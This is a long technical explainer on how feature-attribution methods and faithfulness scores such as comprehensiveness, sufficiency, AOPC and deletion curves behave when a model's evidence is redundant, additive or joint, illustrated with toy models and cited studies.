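# Evaluating feature attributions when evidence is distributed across many input elements

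## Feature attributions and the forms that distributed evidence takes

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input element a number for how much it contributed to that output. Depending on the data, an input element can be an atom or fragment for a model that predicts a molecule's toxicity, a token (a word or part of a word) for a language model, or a pixel or square patch of pixels for an image classifier. People usually view attributions as heatmaps and use them to check whether a model relies on the parts of the input that should matter.

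Attributions can be wrong, so researchers score them. Many of the scores depend only on the few elements with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when those elements are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those elements are kept. Such scores suit an output that depends on one or two elements, but for many outputs the evidence is distributed. This means that no single input element decides the output, because many elements add up, repeat one another or count only together. For example, a financial filing may state the same figure in a table, a chart and a summary, and a model can answer from any of them. The words "not bad", by contrast, express praise only together.

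### What the numbers mean

Let f(x) be the output to explain, for instance the probability of one class, and let x′ be a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image or a text made of mask tokens. Most methods aim at a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness. The numbers for the d input elements sum to the difference between the two outputs:

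φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Each number is then one element's part of that difference, and is meaningful only relative to the reference. Sarpong and Commey give a two-element example, f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), for which integrated gradients gives different but correct answers under two references. With the reference (0, 0), it gives each element 1/2. With (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first element and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the reference.

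The main ways to compute an attribution are these:

- Gradients: take the rate at which the output changes when an element changes very slightly.
- Integrated gradients: average that rate along the straight line from the reference to the input, and multiply by the distance the element travels.
- Leave-one-out, or occlusion: remove one element and record how far the output falls.
- LIME: remove random subsets of elements, fit a linear model to the resulting outputs, with more weight on subsets close to the full input, and report its coefficients.
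- Shapley values: add the elements one at a time and average each element's effect over every possible order of arrival.
- Relevance propagation: start from the output and pass it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

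Attributions can be judged by their faithfulness or their plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does with a given input. Plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the relevant evidence, whatever the model used. The two can easily differ, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* with a small experiment. They designed images in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge both carried information about the label, and trained a network on them. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that marked every object would therefore be unfaithful, even though it would look right to anyone who knew how the images were made. High accuracy on the task does not show which evidence a model uses, since many different rules can fit the same data.

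### Four toy models

Four toy models define the forms of distributed evidence exactly. Each has 20 input elements that are either present or absent, and scores the full input 1 and the empty input 0.

The concentrated model is the ordinary case, included for comparison. One element contributes 0.8 to the score and the other 19 share the remaining 0.2, about 0.0105 each. In the additive model, ten elements contribute 0.07 each and ten contribute 0.03 each. The redundant model gives a score of 1 if any of ten particular elements is present, so each of the ten duplicates the others. The joint model gives a score of 1 only if all of five particular elements are present. In both the redundant and joint models, the remaining elements have no effect on the score.

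In the concentrated and additive models, an element's leave-one-out value equals its contribution, since removing the element lowers the score by exactly that amount. In the redundant model, removing one copy leaves nine others and the score stays at 1, so every element gets 0. In the joint model, removing any of the five elements lowers the score to 0, so each of the five gets 1.

Shapley values need a formula. Write v(S) for the score when only the elements in the set S are present. The Shapley value of element i is

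φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds when it arrives. For the toy models one can skip the sum and think about the orders. In the redundant model the first copy to arrive raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other nine add nothing. Each copy is first in a tenth of all orders, so each gets 0.1. In the joint model the last of the five to arrive makes the whole difference, and each is last in a fifth of all orders, which gives 0.2.

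| Model | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.8 for one element, 0.0105 for each of 19 | the same |
| Additive | 0.07 for each of ten, 0.03 for each of ten | the same |
| Redundant | 0 everywhere | 0.1 for each of ten copies, 0 elsewhere |
| Joint | 1 for each of five, 0 elsewhere | 0.2 for each of five, 0 elsewhere |

The two methods agree when the elements' contributions are additive and differ when elements interact, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out values then no longer satisfy completeness, summing to 0 in the redundant model and to 5 in the joint one.

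On these two models, the gradient gives the same attributions as leave-one-out, and integrated gradients gives the same attributions as Shapley. If each element can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the redundant model can be written as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₀). At the full input, its gradient is 0 for every copy. Integrated gradients from the empty input gives each copy the integral of (1 − α)⁹ from 0 to 1, which is 0.1. For the joint model, x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, the gradient is 1 for every element, and integrated gradients gives each the integral of α⁴, which is 0.2.

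LIME's attributions depend on how it samples random subsets. Suppose each subset keeps each element with probability one half, and a plain linear model is fitted without LIME's extra weight on near-complete subsets. Each of the ten copies then receives only 1/512, because a copy matters only when the other nine are all missing. If there were two copies, each would receive 1/2. So a method of this kind can divide credit sensibly among a few copies but lose nearly all of it when there are many. The same fit gives each of the five joint elements 1/16.

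Redundancy of the milder sort is common in real inputs. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) annotated questions about long documents from two benchmarks, looking for second locations that establish the same fact with the same value. On one benchmark, 19.5 percent of 154 test questions had such a copy outside the location that the benchmark marks as correct. A human review of a subsample found copies that the annotation had missed and raised the estimate to about 30 percent. They also ran ContextCite, a method that fits a sparse linear model to random ablations (removals) of parts of the context. The text block marked as correct had a mean rank of 13.0 when a copy was present, against 2.7 when there was none, and it received about a third of the usual score. All the copies together received about as much as a single block did when there were no copies. The Shapley values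 divide credit the same way in the redundant model, and a test that requires one high-ranked block would count this as a failure.

### Measuring how spread out an attribution is

To measure spread, one first converts each attribution φᵢ into a share pᵢ, which is its absolute value divided by the sum of all the absolute values. Four summaries of these shares are in use or easy to compute.

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is element i's share of the attribution, is 0 bits when one element holds all the attribution and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, when 20 elements hold equal shares. The Gini index instead increases with concentration, from 0 when all d elements have equal shares to nearly 1 when one of many elements holds all the attribution. With the shares in ascending order, it equals (2/d) Σ i·p₍ᵢ₎ − (d + 1)/d. Concentration can also be summarized by the smallest fraction of elements that together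 hold half of the attribution, or by the effective number of elements, 1/Σ pᵢ², which equals k when k elements have equal shares and the rest have none.

For the Shapley values of the toy models they come to the following.

| Model | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Elements holding half | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1.57 | 0.75 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Additive | 4.20 | 0.20 | 40% | 17.2 |
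| Redundant | 3.32 | 0.50 | 25% | 10 |
| Joint | 2.32 | 0.75 | 15% | 5 |

The Gini index is the same for the concentrated model, where one element dominates, and the joint model, where five elements contribute equally. It also depends on how many inert elements the input contains. Appending 80 of them to the additive model raises the Gini index from 0.20 to 0.84 and lowers the share of elements holding half the attribution from 40 to 8 percent, but leaves entropy and the effective number unchanged. The effective number is therefore safer for inputs of varying length, such as texts and molecules, and it is also the easiest measure to interpret.

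Which of two models spreads its attribution over more features can depend on whether the features are counted or measured as a share of all active features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an adversarially trained language model with a standard one. It studies internal features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate components), so it bears on input attributions only by analogy. The paper reports that on one task, 276 features held 90 percent of the attribution in the adversarially trained model, compared with 343 in the standard one. As a share of active features, however, the adversarially trained model's figure was higher, at 23.1 percent compared with 21.3 percent, because the standard model had more active features.

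In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measure how concentrated real input attributions are and introduce a method, also called READ, for VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers. They divide each video into cells, each consisting of one image patch in one frame, and report the smallest share of cells that holds half of the absolute attribution. They also report contiguity, which is the fraction of the top-ranked sixteenth of cells that have at least one neighbour in that group. The ranges below cover three video datasets. Two controls, random scores and a fixed map centred on the frame, use neither the model nor the video.

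| Attribution | Cells holding half | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 1.9–2.8% | 0.86–0.90 |
| MambaLRP (relevance propagation) | 6.6–8.6% | 0.81–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.8–12.2% | 0.45–0.51 |
| Layer-CAM (gradients times activations) | 17.3–17.6% | 0.72–0.77 |
| Random control | 29.3% | 0.21 |
| Centre control | 36.4% | 1.00 |

The share of cells that holds half of the attribution varies by a factor of six to nine between READ and Layer-CAM, even though all the attribution methods describe the same classifiers. The random control's share is 29.3 percent, which matches the value of 1 − 1/√2 expected for independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Perfectly even scores would give 50 percent. A map can therefore look moderately concentrated even if it contains no information.

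Trędowicz and colleagues warn against taking either measure as evidence of faithfulness, noting that the centre control scores a perfect 1.00 on contiguity whatever the video shows. Their faithfulness results support the warning, since the less concentrated MambaLRP scored higher than READ on all three datasets (0.47 to 0.61, against 0.39 to 0.55, for the small version of the classifier). These scores compare how the output rises as top-ranked cells are restored with how it falls as they are removed, with all cells ranked together. Part of READ's concentration also comes from post-processing, which keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block of the network and scales down any cell whose contributions cancel one another.

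### Whether the model's evidence is spread out

The effective number computed from an attribution can be higher or lower than the number of elements the model uses, so it does not establish how many the model uses.

An attribution map can highlight more of the input than the model uses. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and ignores the background. Every relevant pixel therefore matters equally, and the true attribution is known. Integrated gradients passed their test of agreement with the true attribution when the reference was the images' background colour, a very dark grey. With pure black, the default in many applications, it failed, mainly because of lower precision, the portion of the attribution that falls on pixels the network uses. A barely visible change in the reference thus moved attribution onto irrelevant pixels,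 although the network had not changed. Integrated gradients also spreads its scores on a hand-built molecular network.

A map can also be narrower than the evidence. For example, a model might score an input by adding 0.9 if any of ten copies is present and 0.1 if an eleventh element is present. Leave-one-out gives 0.1 to the eleventh element and nothing to the copies. The effective number is therefore 1, although that one element contributes only a tenth of the score.

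A better approach is to examine the model directly by comparing the sum of all single-removal effects, Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without i)], with the effect of removing everything, f(x) − f(x′). If the elements contribute additively, the two are equal. If elements repeat one another, each matters less while the others are present, so the sum is smaller. If they count only together, each removal destroys the contribution of the whole group, so the sum is larger. Removing everything lowers the output by 1 in all four toy models. The single-removal effects sum to 1 in the concentrated and additive models, 0 in the redundant model and 5 in the joint model.

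For 20 elements, the test takes 22 runs of the model, while exact Shapley values take about a million. In an additive model, the test doesn't show how many elements matter, but the effective number of single-removal effects does, because those effects are the elements' contributions.

The test can give misleading results for several reasons. One is the scale of the output. Suppose that 20 elements each add 0.5 to the log-odds of a class, raising them from −5 to 5. On the log-odds scale the test finds perfect additivity. On the probability scale each single removal lowers the output by 0.004, the removals sum to 0.09, and removing everything lowers it by 0.99, so the same model's evidence looks almost wholly redundant. Both results are correct, since a probability near 1 is insensitive to the loss of one element, but a study has to state which scale it used. Rounding can have a similar effect.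 If 250 tokens each add 0.004 to the probability and an interface returns probabilities to two decimals, no single removal changes the reported value. Removing everything also produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, and the model's output on it may be arbitrary.

Mixtures are harder to identify. Suppose 0.8 of the score requires at least one of ten copies and 0.2 requires all of five other elements. The effects of single removals sum to 0 + 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the effect of removing everything, although neither part of the score is additive. It helps to also sum the effects of adding each element alone to the empty input. This second sum is 1 for the concentrated and additive models, 10 for the redundant model, 0 for the joint model and 8 for this mixture. But some mixtures can't be distinguished from the additive model even with both sums. If half of the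 score requires at least one member of a pair and the other half requires both members of a second pair, both sums equal 1.

Adding each input alone is a very simple test when there are only two. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives vision-language models each input separately and checks which of the resulting answers match the answer from both inputs together. If both match, either input sufficed in the paper's terms, and if neither matches, the answer needed both.

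To test whether two elements in a longer input interact, one can remove both and compare the loss with the two separate losses. Starting from the full input of the redundant model, this comparison reveals no interaction, because eight copies remain. An interaction index solves the problem by averaging the comparison over subsets of the other elements. With Shapley-style weights, the index is −1/9 for two of the ten copies and +1/4 for two of the five joint elements, so its sign distinguishes redundant from joint evidence. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested such indices on models that return probabilities for user-supplied options. The indices detected redundant evidence even through an interface that rounds to two decimals, but none of the methods he tried gave reliable error bars for the effect of a single word under that rounding.

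Yuan and colleagues again provide the most direct demonstration, for real documents, of the gap between single and complete removal. They gave four models six-page inputs that contained a fact and at least one copy of it, then covered either the location marked as correct or every annotated location. Between 76 and 94 percent of the correct answers survived the first mask, and between 20 and 53 percent survived the second. For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, removing one location suggested that the answer did not depend on it, but removing all of them changed the answer. Random masks of the same area changed at most about 10 percent. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose inputs with copies, so the figures describe what happens when a copy is present, not how often one is. Some answers survived the second mask because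 the value was still visible elsewhere on the page, so the true gap is probably larger.

Yuan and colleagues also note that when a fact appears in two locations and either is enough, no amount of masking can show which one the model read. Covering one location tests whether the model needs that location, and covering both tests whether the answer depends on the fact. An attribution that gives all the credit to one copy and an attribution that divides it equally may therefore fit the same removal results, and scoring one above the other is then a matter of convention.

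## Scores that use only the top-ranked elements

Any test that removes elements requires choosing how many to remove. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two best-known scores for text, use only the k highest-ranked elements, so the choice of k can determine the result when evidence is distributed.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave both scores their usual form. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. Let f(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, and let Tₖ be the k tokens with the highest attributions. Then

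comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without Tₖ)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(Tₖ alone)

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the top three tokens and 0.8 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The high comprehensiveness and the low sufficiency both support the attribution. Either score can be negative, because a model sometimes becomes more confident when part of the text is removed.

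DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average number of tokens that annotators marked in each dataset. As *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out, scores from different datasets then use different values of k and are not comparable. ERASER's alternative is to cut off the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the drops Δ in the output:

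AOPC = (1/6) × [Δ(0) + Δ(1%) + Δ(5%) + Δ(10%) + Δ(20%) + Δ(50%)]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". For comprehensiveness, Δ(0) is the effect of removing nothing, so it adds a zero to the average. Four of the five nonzero cuts remove at most a fifth of the tokens, so the result still depends mainly on the top-ranked tokens.

Later work kept this format. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same five percentages, alongside a softer way of perturbing tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) evaluates explanations of medical image classifiers using sufficiency, which was still a standard metric.

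### Removing two of twenty elements

The toy models show what these scores measure when the right answer is known. The table below uses k = 2. The correct ranking orders the elements by Shapley value, and the random control is the average score over all rankings.

| Model | Comprehensiveness, correct | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, correct | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
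| Additive | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Joint | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

In the concentrated model, the correct ranking scores 0.81, far above the random control. Nearly all of that score comes from one element, so a ranking with this element first and the other 19 scrambled gets the same score. In the additive model, the correct ranking scores 0.14, the highest score possible, and the worst ranking scores 0.06.

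On the redundant model, comprehensiveness is 0 for every ranking until k reaches 10, because a single remaining copy keeps the output at 1. At k = 10 the correct ranking scores 1, while a random ranking has a 1 in 184,756 chance of removing exactly the ten copies. Sufficiency is too easy to satisfy on the same model. Any ranking with at least one copy in its top two gets a perfect 0, and 76 percent of random rankings have one there.

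The joint model reverses the behavior of the two scores. Removing any of the five elements reduces the output to 0, so a ranking gets the maximum comprehensiveness score even if only one of them is in its top k. Sufficiency fails for every ranking when k is below 5, because the output is 0 unless all five elements are present.

The attributions behind the correct rankings are equally good in all four models, yet their comprehensiveness ranges from 0 to 1. The score therefore measures how concentrated the model's evidence is as much as how good the attribution is. A reader who compared the concentrated and additive models by this score would conclude that the concentrated model's attributions are almost six times as faithful.

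*Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines the lowest and highest AOPC scores attainable on short sentences from a sentiment dataset. These limits vary between language models and, for a single model, between sentences. A raw score of 0.3 can therefore be close to the maximum for one input and mediocre for another.

DeYoung and colleagues reported a random control for the related reason that the scores depend on the underlying model. Their results for LIME, arranged here by the average length of the texts, give an idea of how much raw comprehensiveness can vary for a single attribution method:

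| Dataset | Mean tokens per text | LIME | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| FEVER | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

LIME's score falls steadily as texts get longer. The cuts are percentages, so the fall is not simply due to removing a smaller share of longer texts. Evidence may be more spread out in longer texts, but LIME may also do worse on them. For the two datasets with the longest texts, DeYoung and colleagues had to use a different model, which performed poorly at the task itself. It is not possible to separate these explanations using the scores alone.

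Researchers have tried to make scores comparable by rescaling them. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) adjusts for the output on an empty, zeroed-out text and then divides by the random control, so values above 1 mean better than random. In the toy models the empty input scores 0, so only the division has an effect. After it, comprehensiveness at k = 2 is 8.1 for the concentrated model and 1.4 for the additive one, and the gap between them is as large as before. The redundant model's score becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

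Rescaling scores so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1 works better. Correct rankings of the concentrated and additive models then both get 1. The redundant model still gives 0/0 at k = 2, because its best and worst rankings have the same score there and no rescaling can separate them. Finding the best and worst scores also requires a search over orderings. *Normalized AOPC* finds that, on short sentences, a beam search, which saves computation by following only the most promising partial orderings, ranks explanations almost identically to the exact calculation.

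### Outputs close to their maximum

Comprehensiveness can also be low because the model is confident. In the earlier example, the model's log-odds are −5 + 0.5n when n of its 20 elements are present. Removing two elements removes a tenth of the evidence and lowers the log-odds from 5 to 4, but the probability only falls from 0.993 to 0.982, so comprehensiveness at k = 2 is 0.011. If the constant were −6, the model would be slightly less confident, and the same removal would lower the probability by 0.029.

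This also compresses the differences between good and bad attributions. Suppose ten of the elements each add 0.7 to the log-odds and the other ten each add 0.3. At k = 2, the best ranking scores 0.020 and the worst 0.005. Measured as shares of the total change in log-odds, the same rankings score 0.14 and 0.06, as in the additive model. Computing comprehensiveness on the log-odds scale therefore removes the compression, but the score remains low because the evidence is still spread out.

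Small values of k are even less informative when the evaluation records only whether the predicted class changes, as in Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. In the model with 20 equal elements and a constant of −5, the class has a probability above one half until ten elements are removed, so every ranking would score 0 at k = 2. Sun and colleagues avoid this by averaging over values of k up to the length of the input.

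### Overlap with annotations and between methods

Other top-k scores compare the selected elements with a set chosen by people or by another attribution method. Precision at k is the share of the top k elements that annotators marked. Intersection over union, or IoU, also penalizes marked elements that the selection missed:

IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Here A is the set of selected elements and G is the set that annotators marked. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a match when its intersection over union (IoU) with a marked passage exceeds 0.5.

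Suppose annotators mark all ten copies in the redundant model. A correct top two then has a precision of 1 but an IoU of 0.2, because two elements cannot cover ten. If annotators mark only one copy, an attribution that divides the credit equally has an expected precision of 0.1, even though it is correct. DeYoung and colleagues note that marked passages are generally enough to justify a label without including all the evidence for it, and they collected exhaustive annotations for parts of several datasets.

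Even with exhaustive annotations, these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotators, and not how much the model's output depends on the chosen elements. ERASER reports a case where the two differ, on a dataset of articles about clinical trials. Attention weights, which some researchers use as attributions, agreed with the annotators far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014 for the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision over all cut-offs). But removing the tokens with the highest attention hardly changed the output, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002, compared with −0.001 for the random control.

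Top-k agreement compares an attribution method's selections with those of a second method instead of with annotators'. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compute the share of methods that select each token, then average these shares over all tokens selected by at least one method. If two methods have s tokens in common among their top k, the score is k/(2k − s), which is 1 when the selections are identical and 0.5 when they don't overlap.

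Agreement of this kind rises with k even if the attributions are worthless. Two random rankings of 20 elements have an average agreement of 0.53 at k = 2, about 0.67 at k = 10 and necessarily 1 at k = 20. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes the dilemma in choosing k, since a low k leaves out important tokens, while a high k includes unimportant ones and inflates the agreement.

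Low agreement does not prove error either. In the additive model, ten elements tie for first place. Two methods that are correct except for tiny independent errors would each pick two of the ten more or less at random, and their selections would share no element in 62 percent of cases.

### Where to cut a heatmap

A threshold score selects every element whose attribution exceeds a chosen value. The number selected can then vary with the input, but the threshold creates a similar problem. Kamp and colleagues criticize a fixed cut-off of 0.1 used in earlier work, because individual attributions tend to shrink as sentences get longer. In the toy models, that cut-off would select one element in the concentrated model and none in the additive one.

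Setting the threshold relative to the highest attribution helps only partly. If one element contributes 0.2 of the evidence and sixteen others contribute 0.05 each, a threshold at 30 percent of the maximum selects only the largest element, which has a fifth of the evidence. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent selects all seventeen.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured the effect of the choice of threshold using images of skin lesions. Aksoy trained a network to separate melanoma from other lesions and applied seven attribution methods to 500 test images, 167 of them melanomas. After scaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, Aksoy cut it at 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 and computed the IoU with a mask of the lesion at each threshold. The area under the resulting curve, called AUC-IoU, removes the need to choose a single threshold.

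| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (scores image regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
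| Plain integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, where it overtakes XRAI. It rises because the other methods' scores fall while its own IoU stays the same to four decimals, as would happen if its heatmap had only two distinct values. Grad-CAM and the SmoothGrad variant also swap places between 0.3 and 0.5. A study that reported a single threshold could have found either XRAI or LIME to be the best method.

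Aksoy claims in the abstract that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but this overstates the instability because the figure comes from comparing each method's IoU with its own AUC-IoU. Plain integrated gradients shows the largest swing, from −33 to +203 percent, yet it ranks last at all three thresholds. The comparison also has a built-in offset, since AUC-IoU is an area over a threshold range only 0.9 wide. A constant IoU therefore comes out 10 percent lower as an area, which accounts for all of LIME's reported difference.

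Averaging over thresholds removes the need to choose one, but the score still depends on the size of the annotated region. Most methods scored higher on large lesions than on small ones. Grad-CAM, for example, rose from 0.046 to 0.171. Part of that increase would occur by chance. Large lesions in this study fill at least 14 percent of the image. On a lesion of exactly that size, a map of uniform random scores between 0 and 1 would have an AUC-IoU of about 0.105, and it would score higher on a larger lesion. Plain integrated gradients averaged 0.087 on large lesions and the blur variant averaged 0.096, both below chance. The study has no random control, which would have revealed this.

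A more basic limit is that overlap with a lesion mask measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the network used the surrounding skin, a faithful heatmap would have a low IoU at every threshold. Aksoy's results are good evidence that the choice of threshold affects measured overlap, but Aksoy leaves the threshold's effect on faithfulness scores to future work.

### Choosing how many elements to remove

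Kamp and colleagues propose deriving k from each attribution. Their rule selects a token if its attribution is higher than those of both neighbouring tokens and above the sentence average. They tested it with six attribution methods on pairs of sentences averaging 21 tokens, of which annotators had marked about four. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 7.3 for integrated gradients. For the two methods they examined most closely, agreement with other methods improved by up to 0.10 over a fixed k of 1, but there was no improvement over fixed values above 5.

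The toy elements have no neighbours, so only the second condition applies to them. Shapley values in each model average 0.05, and selecting every element above that average correctly gives k = 1 for the concentrated model, 10 for the additive and redundant models, and 5 for the joint one. The next table compares the resulting comprehensiveness with the score at k = 2 and with an average over cuts of 1, 2, 4 and 10 elements, which correspond to ERASER's 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The average leaves out ERASER's 1 percent cut, which would be less than one of the 20 elements. Each cell gives the score for the correct ranking, then the score for the random control.

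| Model | k = 2 | Average over cuts | k chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.81 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.05 |
| Additive | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.50 |
| Redundant | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 1 / 0.00 |
| Joint | 1 / 0.45 | 1 / 0.60 | 1 / 0.81 |

Choosing k per input fixes the redundant model's failure and brings the additive model's scores close to the concentrated model's. It also improves the joint model's sufficiency from 1 to a perfect 0. Comprehensiveness becomes less informative for the joint model, because five elements drawn at random usually include at least one of the five that matter.

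All this depends on the attribution being right. Leave-one-out gives every element of the redundant model a 0, so no element exceeds the average and none is removed. On real text, the comparison with neighbours also causes a problem for removal tests. When two adjacent tokens repeat each other, the rule selects only the higher-scoring one, and the other can keep the output unchanged. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* defends the comparison by arguing that runs of high-scoring neighbours would otherwise raise k and inflate agreement. That reason is sensible for measuring agreement but weaker for removing all the evidence.

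Removal scores are also unfair when k differs between methods. With the averages above, integrated gradients would remove about 60 percent more tokens than SHAP and could have higher comprehensiveness for that reason alone. In the additive model, removing two random elements lowers the output by 0.10 on average, while removing only the best element lowers it by 0.07.

Sun and colleagues faced this problem because they compared single tokens with pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages. For each input, they count the tokens in the top-ranked pairs of passages and have every other method remove that many, with a random control matched to the average number. k therefore varies by input but not by method, as a removal test requires. However, matching the number of tokens doesn't help when k is too small for every method, so all the failures at k = 2 remain.

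Averaging over several cuts requires no decision about k and helps with redundant evidence, but the improvement in the table is partly luck, because the largest cut removes ten elements, exactly the number of copies. With eleven copies, every ranking would again get 0. The same cut lowers the joint model's sufficiency from 1 to 0.75, but would not lower it for a group of eleven elements. Averaging does little to make the additive and concentrated models comparable. The additive model's correct ranking still scores 1.4 times the random control, as it does at k = 2.

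Removing more elements would detect larger groups, and continuing until none are left gives the curves over the whole ranking covered in the next section. But Sridhar and colleagues observe that the distortion caused by missing elements grows with the share removed.

Another response is to group the elements. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* studies attributions for groups of features, such as the pixels in a patch, as a way to reduce disagreement between explanation methods and between faithfulness metrics. If the five elements of the joint model were merged into one, that element would decide the output alone and every top-k score would work. The same is true of the ten copies. However, this requires finding the groups first, and a wrong grouping hides how credit is divided among the elements in a group.

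### Why short explanations remain useful

Readers of explanations can use only a few reasons at a time. Sun and colleagues account for this limit in their criteria, scoring an explanation as simpler when its attribution falls on fewer elements. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) restricts some of its measures to the top k tokens because users often attend to a few causes of an event rather than all of them.

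In some settings the law requires a selection. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines what faithfulness means for such notices. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the notice may not omit any principal reason. The interpretation prescribes no single method for choosing them. In 2025 the regulator withdrew guidance that explained how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the notification requirement remains in force after a 2026 revision of the rules.

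If a lender's notice names two factors, a score at k = 2 is a reasonable way to test it. But a short notice is no reason to test only the top few factors of the underlying attribution, because the lender can compute and check the attribution for all factors and then select which ones to name.

Selecting the top factors is difficult when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved applicant among the factors, then reports those with the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The two interacting factors receive 2 each, so a two-reason notice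 names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The two removal scores rank the notices differently in this case. The notice that names missed payments and credit use has the highest comprehensiveness, with a drop of 7, compared with 5.5 for the notice that the procedure selects. The selected notice has better sufficiency, because its two factors alone preserve 5.5 of the total of 9.5, while missed payments and credit use preserve only 3.

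Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, which amounts to leave-one-out, would fix this example. Shanklin and colleagues describe another example, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is unfavourable. When both are unfavourable, this ranking would give neither any credit, because correcting one alone leaves the penalty in place. A useful notice would have to name both factors and explain that improving only one will not help.

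## Removing or adding elements one by one along the whole ranking

Deletion and insertion curves show the model's output after each element is removed or added, through the whole ranking, so there is no need to choose k. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them for image classifiers in 2018, along with the attribution method RISE. The curves are now among the most widely used tests of faithfulness.

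### How the curves work

A deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Rank the input elements from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Swap the first element for a replacement value, such as a black pixel or a mask token.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output, usually the probability of the class it predicted for the full input.
4. Continue down the ranking until no element is left, then take the area under the recorded outputs.

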